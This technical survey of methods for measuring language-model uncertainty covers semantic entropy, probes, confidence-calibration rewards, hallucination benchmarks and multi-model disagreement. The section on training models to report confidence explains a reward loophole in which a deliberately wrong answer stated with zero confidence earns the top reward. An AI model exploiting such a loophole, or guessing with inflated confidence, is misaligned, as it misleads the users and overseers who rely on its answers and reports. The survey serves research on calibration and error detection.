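*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still groups answers, but it uses the distance between their embeddings instead of an entailment model. This requires choosing a cut-off for how close answers must be to share a group. McCabe and colleagues tried a simple method of this type on questions that drew several different answers. Its agreement with the human sorter fell from 82% to 66% as they raised the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.15.

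Other methods treat the answers as a network in which similar answers have strong links. Deg uses each answer's average similarity to the others. EigV estimates the number of different meanings from the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the answers are:

EigV = sum over eigenvalues of max(0, 1 − λ)

If the answers form three groups, the answers within each group are identical, and there is no similarity between groups, EigV is exactly 3. Partial similarity between the groups gives a value below 3.

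### The first results and later tests

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of language models, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages. Length-normalised entropy without grouping reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping answers by meaning added only 0.02 to 0.03. They also found that, on TriviaQA, ten sampled answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong, compared with 1.9 when it got the question right.

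Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage for semantic entropy, which had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy without grouping. They withheld the source passages supplied with some datasets because the models made too few errors when they had the passages.

For longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which were split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy across the questions. Comparing whole biographies instead could count differences in which facts they covered as uncertainty. The method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

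Semantic entropy has done less well in later comparisons. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by how well they detected wrong answers from five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Allowing for statistical error, semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. EigV and kernel language entropy, which also uses a network of similarities, were both in the top three.

Plain entropy over the strings ranked third or fourth, above the method that Kuhn and colleagues designed to improve on it. McCabe's and Farquhar's teams both asked for one brief sentence per answer, so answer length probably doesn't explain the reversal. The two teams used different language models, grouping models and correctness labels, any of which could have contributed.

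Deg and EigV are also the two similarity-based methods that Ou and colleagues found to do best overall. Similarity-based scores are therefore a reasonable default for short factual answers. But they still measure variation, so they are also less reliable for questions that have several good answers.

### Testing whether consistency tracks correctness

All these scores assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, tested three versions of this assumption:

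- **Sim-Correct:** right answers are more similar to other right answers than wrong answers are to right ones.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
- **Sim-Any:** right answers are more similar to all the other samples than wrong answers are.

Only Sim-Any can be used to design a score that works in practice, because the other two require knowing which answers are right. For each version, the researchers used a one-sided t-test to compare the two average similarities, first over whole datasets and then over smaller groups of questions.

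The experiments used eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and text-to-SQL, where a language model turns a request into a database query. They sampled 30 outputs per question at six temperatures and measured similarity mostly by shared words. All three versions held on average on every dataset, and Sim-Correct had the largest differences.

The pattern was weakest for summaries, probably because good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. It was also weaker on two text-to-SQL datasets for a model fine-tuned for the task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model's wrong queries vary less.

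A positive average difference is a low bar. Thirty samples give 435 pairs per question, and pairs that share an answer are not independent, so even a small difference can look statistically secure. How well similarity separates right outputs from wrong ones is more useful to know, and Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs for three of the datasets:

| Confidence score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Spider (text-to-SQL) |
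|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mean similarity to the other samples | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean of the similarities | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

On the two question-answering datasets, the similarity scores and the correctness labels are both computed by counting shared words, which could inflate the result for the reasons Santilli and colleagues give. Spider does not have this problem, because the researchers labelled queries by running them on the database. Similarity had its largest lead on Spider, which is good evidence that the advantage is real.

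The same tests include a version of eccentricity, with AUROCs of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. Ou and colleagues' figures for eccentricity were also well below 0.5. Eccentricity rises as answers spread out, so a program that uses it as a confidence score would reverse the ranking. This now seems the most likely explanation for both sets of results.

Sim-Any can hold on average and still fail on a particular question. Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives a different wrong answer. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, each of the six has an average similarity of 5/9 to the other samples and each right answer has 2/9, so the repeated wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

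### Confident errors

If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, there is one group with a probability of 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A score based only on the variation among these samples cannot detect the error, because ten identical right answers would also show no variation. Farquhar and colleagues say they designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next, not for errors a model has learned from its training data.

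TruthfulQA tests for such learned errors with questions about common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples averaged 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for confident errors on ordinary trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

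On four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Some correct answers vary more than these errors and so look less certain, which is how an AUROC can fall below 0.5. But token probability, which does not depend on agreement between samples, also did poorly on the self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

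Semantic entropy can therefore have a lower AUROC on a more accurate model than on a less accurate one. The overall AUROC is an average over the types of error, weighted by how common each is. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If 20% of a model's errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC is 0.81. If a better model eliminates most of the inconsistent errors, so that 60% of the remaining errors are self-consistent, the overall AUROC falls to 0.63 because semantic entropy is worse at detecting the errors that remain.

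Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. When they asked the same questions again with an added introduction, such as a message in a child's voice asking for help with a school project, the model got some of them wrong.

Simhi and colleagues used three measures to find how many of these errors looked certain: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain. These percentages cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't estimate how often a model is confidently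 wrong in ordinary use.

The effect was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The confident errors also overlapped between two different introductions much more than expected by chance, so they are not just measurement noise.

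Because these errors depend on the prompt, rewording the question can expose some of them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two language models each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. They call errors that some rewording corrects "semantic illusions" and errors that remain after every rewording "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that changes between samples of the same prompt.

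Among questions that at least one rewording corrected, the median share of paraphrases that got a right answer was 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model. If paraphrases were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 75% to 85% of the time. They would therefore usually reveal disagreement, but the wrong answer would still win a majority vote.

Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model openly expressed doubt, even though a reader can already see that doubt. Errors that persisted through every rewording were the hardest to detect and correct. Answers from another model can reveal some of these errors if that model does not make the same ones.

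### The cost of extra samples

Drawing ten samples in addition to the answer the user sees means generating eleven answers instead of one. Grouping the ten samples takes at most 45 comparisons in each direction, but the entailment model is small, so generation uses most of the compute. Long text takes much more compute to check. The biographies in Farquhar and colleagues' test contained about seven claims each. With two questions per claim and three new answers per question, checking one biography takes about 42 extra answers.

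Kuhn and colleagues found no significant improvement in error detection beyond ten samples. McCabe and colleagues found that ten samples are too few to measure the entropy itself, because they miss rare meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% is absent from a set of ten samples 60% of the time.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and McCabe and colleagues adapt one of their corrections, which uses the number of groups that contain only one answer. In the BSkyB example, one of the ten answers is alone in its group, so the standard estimate is that the sample covers 1 − 1/10 = 90% of the distribution. The ecologists' formula then raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues' version was more accurate than the uncorrected entropy for all five models on all four datasets, and it doesn't require generating more answers.

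Changing the sampling temperature affects the result without adding computation. With greedy decoding the entropy is always zero, while a very high temperature produces nonsense. Kuhn and colleagues got the best error detection at a temperature of 0.5.

Drawing more samples does little to reveal confident errors. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, ten samples will all agree 90% of the time, and a hundred will all agree 37% of the time. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses less computation by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, without sampling when the model is in use.

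## Getting confidence from the model itself

Sampling ten extra answers takes a lot of compute, and it can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. A developer can instead estimate confidence from the model itself by asking it how confident it is, reading its confidence from the network's internal state, training it to report confidence accurately, or replacing its single set of weights with a range of plausible ones. Anyone can ask for a percentage in a chat window, but the other three methods require access to the weights.

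### Asking the model

The simplest method, which researchers call verbalised confidence, is to tell the model to end its answer with a percentage. This adds only a few tokens. But the model predicts the percentage in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that answers marked "90%" are right 90% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how far off the percentages can be. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The model got 40% of the questions right. Its ECE was 0.53, so its stated confidence was off by 53 percentage points on average, and its AUROC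 was 0.54, barely better than guessing. This is a hard test for the method because it used the base model, which had not been further trained to follow instructions.

Results for models with further training are mixed. Damani and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was too high. Mei and colleagues (2025) also found overconfidence in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that longer reasoning could make it worse. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests, verbalised confidence had the largest drop in performance when questions had several valid answers.

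Another method, P(True), uses a token probability instead of a written number. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A program puts the question and the answer into a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The program reads the probability that the network gives to "True" as the next token.

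If "True" gets a probability of 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling the two gives a confidence of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The method needs one more short run of the model and access to token probabilities. If the provider hides them, a developer can ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies, but that again requires the extra computation of repeated sampling.

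P(True) can fail badly on some tasks. Ou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.37 on mathematics, which means that wrong solutions tended to get a higher probability of "True" than right ones. They also object that asking a model to judge itself mixes its lack of knowledge with its sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. A developer who changes the wording of the true-or-false question should therefore test the score again. Because the same network writes the answer and judges it, a misconception from training can affect both steps.

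### Reading the internal state

A network's activations, the vectors it computes while generating each token, may contain information about an answer's correctness that doesn't appear in the text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on these vectors to detect false statements, and Orgad and colleagues (2025) found information about truthfulness in them that the output doesn't reveal.

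To build such a detector, known as a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves one activation vector h for each response, and labels the response right or wrong. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b for

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe takes almost no extra computation to run, since the model produces h anyway. Unlike semantic entropy, it could detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because it learns from correctness labels rather than from agreement between answers.

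The main weakness of probes is that they may not work on new topics. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of a model that had learned to answer HotpotQA questions, and another on a model that had learned mathematics. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier that reads the question and the whole response. They then tested both kinds of detector on the same type of question and on datasets that played no part in the training:

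| Detector | AUROC, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, new datasets | ECE, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Full classifier, HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Probe, mathematics | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Full classifier, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

On HotpotQA, the probe learned little more than the model's average success rate. The model was right 63% of the time, and predicting 63% for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23, slightly better than the probe's 0.24. The probe's ECE of 0.10 looks respectable only because the test questions were about as hard as the training questions.

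The full classifier also dropped close to chance on new datasets, so the probe's simplicity can't be the whole problem. But the researchers took activations from only one layer, and a probe on another layer might do better. For now, developers should collect labelled answers on every topic where the system will use the probe.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* describes probes that can be trained without correctness labels. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict from a single response whether that entropy is high or low. According to the paper, these probes transfer to new data better than probes trained on correctness. They are also easier to retrain for a new topic, because the developer needs only questions, not reference answers.

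The disadvantage is that even a probe of this kind that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss confident errors, because semantic entropy misses them too.

### Training the model to report its confidence

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing gets 0.2 on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a lucky guess stated with 100% confidence gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

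Benchmarks create a similar incentive for developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that models keep making things up partly because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining. A developer who trains a model to admit ignorance may lower its score.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about the problem, gives an answer, analyses how sure it can be, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

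reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

It isn't obvious that this reward leaves accuracy alone, since a model might give up some right answers to improve its calibration. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average of (q − y)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives

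expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. That maximum is p², so the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

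Rewarding calibration alone would not work, because the honest 60% answer would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% would earn 0, the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier methods had this loophole. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty creates the same loophole even when correctness is also rewarded, because the honest 60% answer then earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still below 0. The researchers prove that combining the correctness reward with a suitably scaled penalty that has an upper limit, as the Brier score does, avoids the loophole.

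RLCR trains a model to guess with low stated confidence when it is unsure, rather than to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 10% earns an average reward of 0.01, slightly more than saying nothing useful. The system around the model therefore needs a rule for handling low-confidence answers.

To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of the modified HotpotQA questions, once with the usual reward and once with RLCR. They then tested each version on HotpotQA and on six datasets that it had not trained on:

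| | Base model | Usual reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, HotpotQA | 40% | 63% | 62% |
| AUROC, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Right answers, new datasets | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| AUROC, new datasets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| ECE, new datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The version with the usual reward seems to have ended up stating a confidence close to 100% for every answer. A model that always states 100% has an AUROC of 0.5, and its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. This version's error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.37 on HotpotQA and all 0.46 on the new datasets.

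In the MIT News article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), the study's co-lead author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The measurements support this only for datasets outside the training task, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. On the training tasks themselves, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 for HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 for mathematics. This is probably because the model became right more often while its confidence was already near the maximum, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed without the model learning anything about its own limits.

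MIT News also reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%, which fits the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the new datasets the error fell by a little over half, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still too large for a user to trust a stated 80%. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would also have a very low ECE, so the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that RLCR taught the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After training on mathematics, the AUROC gain on new datasets was smaller, with 0.60 for RLCR and 0.52 for the usual reward.

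On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, because the text a reasoning model writes before its answer has usually already determined that answer. The token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than RLCR's. A developer with labelled answers from a single task could convert them into calibrated probabilities without retraining the model. On new datasets, RLCR had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities.

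The confidence a model reports also depends on what counted as correct in training. On HotpotQA, an answer had to match the reference string exactly, so RLCR penalised high confidence in a correct answer with different wording. A model trained this way may report low confidence because it is unsure of the expected phrasing.

RLCR responses average 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the usual reward. Most of the difference is the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the model with the usual reward improved its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The better calibration therefore comes mostly from the change in the reward, and a developer who has to save tokens can leave out the analysis and keep much of the benefit.

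Calibrated confidence can also improve the answers. When the researchers sampled several responses and weighted each one's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with a plain majority vote. But the RLCR model could still contradict itself, for instance by giving one answer 70% confidence in one run and an incompatible answer 60% in another. Its confidences in competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but more on other datasets.

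### How often current models guess

Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, AA-Omniscience, tests whether models admit that they don't know something. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, runs it on new models as they appear. The original version has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm reports

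hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. It also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When GPT-5.6 Sol didn't get a question right, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. GPT-6 Astra declined far more often and still got 4 percentage points more of the questions right.

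The firm released a harder version in October that dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish the models, so rates from the two versions aren't strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, but it gave wrong answers far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and fewer than 5% wrong. A user who cannot check answers is better off with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

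The hallucination rate measures a model's willingness to abstain, not its calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. If it answers every question, it gets 600 right and 400 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%. The rate falls to 0% if it declines them all. Its knowledge and confidence are the same in both cases, and only its threshold for answering differs. Answering also earns the higher net score, because a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses and most of the answers are right.

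A model can therefore get a low rate simply by declining many questions. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a September ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the net score: a model that declines every question scores 0, which would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested in November 2025. AA-Omniscience cannot measure calibration, because it records whether the model answered and whether it was correct, but not how confident it was.

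### Uncertainty over the weights

Training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. These alternatives may agree on familiar questions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian methods use that disagreement by treating the weights as uncertain and averaging the predictions:

p(answer | question) = average of p(answer | question, weights) over plausible weights

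Suppose one plausible version of the model gives answer A a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the system reports maximum uncertainty even though each version is confident. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, which the formula splits into 0.47 bits for the average entropy of the two predictions and 0.53 bits for the disagreement between them. The disagreement is epistemic uncertainty in the textbook sense, and it makes up more than half of the total.

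A language model has billions of weights, which makes a distribution over all of them impractical. Researchers therefore work with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

For a square matrix with 3,584 rows, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 12.8 million numbers. LoRA with rank 8, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, adjusts 57,344.

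Bayesian LoRA puts a probability distribution over this correction. One existing version, BLoB, learns a mean and a spread for every number in A, which adds about 1.6 million parameters to the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this to 912. Jha is one of the authors, and they call the method ScalaBL. It places a list s of eight numbers between the two thin matrices:

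W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

Each number in s scales one of the eight components of the correction up or down. ScalaBL learns A and B as ordinary single values and samples only s:

s = mean + spread × random noise

Eight means and eight spreads make 16 extra parameters per matrix, however large the matrix is. Qwen2.5-7B has 57 adapted matrices, which gives the total of 912. For the 32-billion-parameter version, ScalaBL adds 2,064 parameters and BLoB adds about 5.2 million.

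During training, the program draws new noise at every step, so the model has to do well across a range of values of s. The training objective also penalizes moving away from a standard normal distribution, because otherwise the spreads could shrink towards zero and the method would become ordinary LoRA. In use, the program draws ten values of s, runs the model once with each, and averages the probabilities of the possible answers.

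Samplawski and colleagues tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, mostly about common sense and school science. The ECE, compared with ordinary LoRA, was:

| Dataset | LoRA, 7B | ScalaBL, 7B | LoRA, 32B | ScalaBL, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-Small | 0.201 | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| Winogrande-Medium | 0.161 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.101 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
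| ARC-Easy | 0.042 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| BoolQ | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

On the smaller model, ScalaBL removed about half to three quarters of the calibration error and changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. BLoB did slightly better on five of the six datasets but added nearly 1,800 times as many parameters. Ordinary LoRA was already better calibrated on the larger model, where ScalaBL cut the error by about 15% on four datasets and made no real difference on the other two. Averaging three separately fine-tuned copies of the larger model gave a lower ECE than ScalaBL on five of the six datasets, but required training three times as many parameters.

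These results are about calibration, and the paper reports no AUROC. It does report the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), which depends on both calibration and ranking. On Winogrande-Small, ScalaBL lowered it from 1.94 to 0.51. Most of that improvement must come from removing excess confidence, because ScalaBL was right 79% of the time on these two-option questions, and giving the chosen option a probability of 79% every time would score 0.52. Rescaling all the model's confidences by one number learned from labelled answers also removes excess confidence and takes much less computation, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

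Calibration was worse on harder material. After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA's school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model answered about 53% of university-level chemistry and physics questions correctly. The ECE on both subjects was about 0.23 with ordinary LoRA and between 0.16 and 0.17 with ScalaBL. Each of these tests had only about 100 questions.

ScalaBL saves memory but not time, because it still needs ten runs of the model for each question. Samplawski and colleagues also tested it only on questions where the model picks from a fixed list of options. For open questions, each sampled set of weights would produce its own answer, and a program would have to group the answers by meaning, which risks the same grouping errors as in semantic entropy.

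All ten draws also share A, B and the frozen weights W₀. They differ only in how strongly the eight components of each correction apply. If the original model learned a misconception from its training data, that misconception will probably persist in every draw. A model from another developer, trained on different data, is more likely to give a different answer.

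## Comparing the answers of different models

Hamidieh and colleagues use disagreement between models to detect confident errors. Their method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models whose weights and token probabilities are hidden.

### The three formulas

The developer samples n answers from the model being checked and n from each of several other models. A program measures the similarity s of two answers by the cosine between their embeddings. Then

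within-model variation = 1 − (1/n²) × sum over pairs of s(answer j, answer k)

total uncertainty = 1 − average over the other models of [(1/n²) × sum over pairs of s(answer j, other model's answer k)]

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − within-model variation

Within-model variation is nearly the same as the dispersion score for repeated answers. Total uncertainty is one minus the model's average similarity to the other models.

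Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Its samples have a similarity of 1 to each other, so its variation is 0. Two other models give answers with similarities of 0.2 and 0.4 to the wrong one. The average is 0.3, so the total uncertainty is 0.7, all of it epistemic. If the model at 0.4 switches to the same wrong answer, the total drops to 0.4. If all three models give that answer, the total drops to 0, the same score that three right answers would get.

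Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty as the sum of the other two quantities, but the variation among the model's own answers cancels out in that sum. A developer who only wants the total can therefore compute it without comparing those answers with one another.

The epistemic part is harder to interpret on its own. Suppose one model answers "1998" in half its samples and "1999" in the rest, while a second model always answers "1998". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and others 0, the variation and the total are both 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty, which is the total minus the variation, is then 0 even though the two models behave differently. If the first model instead answers "1998" 60% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty is −0.08. Variation is itself a warning sign, and the total includes it, so the total is the better score for answers that vary.

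### Tests on small models

The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks were seven question-answering datasets, school mathematics (GSM8K), German-to-English translation (WMT16) and news summaries (XSum). To keep the number of samples equal, the researchers computed variation from ten answers by one model and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five. A larger language model judged correctness. Averaged over the five models, the AUROCs were:

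| Task | Variation | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Total uncertainty had the highest average on every task. The gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA is the most convincing of the large ones, because the models got 29 to 42 questions wrong there, compared with only three to nine on CoQA and WMT16. The models answered only 100 questions from each dataset. With five wrong answers and 95 right ones, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.24 either way. All five models answered the same questions, so averaging over them reduces this error less than it would if each had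 answered different ones.

Drawing more samples from a single model did not produce the same gain. In a separate test on TriviaQA, the variation among Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.71 with five samples and 0.76 with twenty, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87. The method was designed for cases where a model answers consistently but may be wrong. Among the most self-consistent 5% of answers across all the datasets, wrong answers also had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones.

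The researchers also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains on TruthfulQA and QASPER to questions that have several good answers or several ways to phrase one. Tomov and colleagues found the same weakness in a score based on three models' disagreement. The average AUROC on XSum rose by 0.10, even though a news story has many acceptable summaries. Most of that gain came from weak models, and the scores for Llama and Qwen got slightly worse.

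### Why overlapping right answers help

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models tended to be more useful on datasets where the models had similar strengths. The AUROC of epistemic uncertainty had a correlation of +0.72 with the overlap between the models' sets of correctly answered questions. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the accuracy that a perfect chooser among the models could add to the best single model. Both figures come from about ten datasets, so they are rough.

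A simple case explains the pattern. Suppose a developer compares a model with just one other and records only whether they agree. Let d(wrong) be the share of the model's wrong answers on which the other model disagrees, and d(right) the same share for its right answers. Then

AUROC = ½ + ½ × [d(wrong) − d(right)]

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and disagreement between them is used to predict the first model's errors. If they get the same 80 right and give different wrong answers to the other 20, they disagree on exactly the questions the first model gets wrong, so the AUROC is 1. If each instead gets 20 questions right that the other gets wrong, they still disagree on all of the first model's errors, but they also disagree on 20 of its 80 correct answers, and the AUROC falls to 0.88. Between them, the second pair answers all 100 questions correctly, so a person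 who could tell which model to believe would prefer it. A disagreement score doesn't show which model is right, so it marks a correct answer as uncertain when the other model gets the question wrong.

The method can also fail because of the formula's second term, d(wrong). If the two models get the same 80 questions right and give the same wrong answer to each of the remaining 20, d(wrong) is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The method therefore works best when models agree on the right answers but give different wrong ones. Whether real models do this has to be tested.

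### How often models make the same mistake

When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random picking among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, whose questions mostly have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

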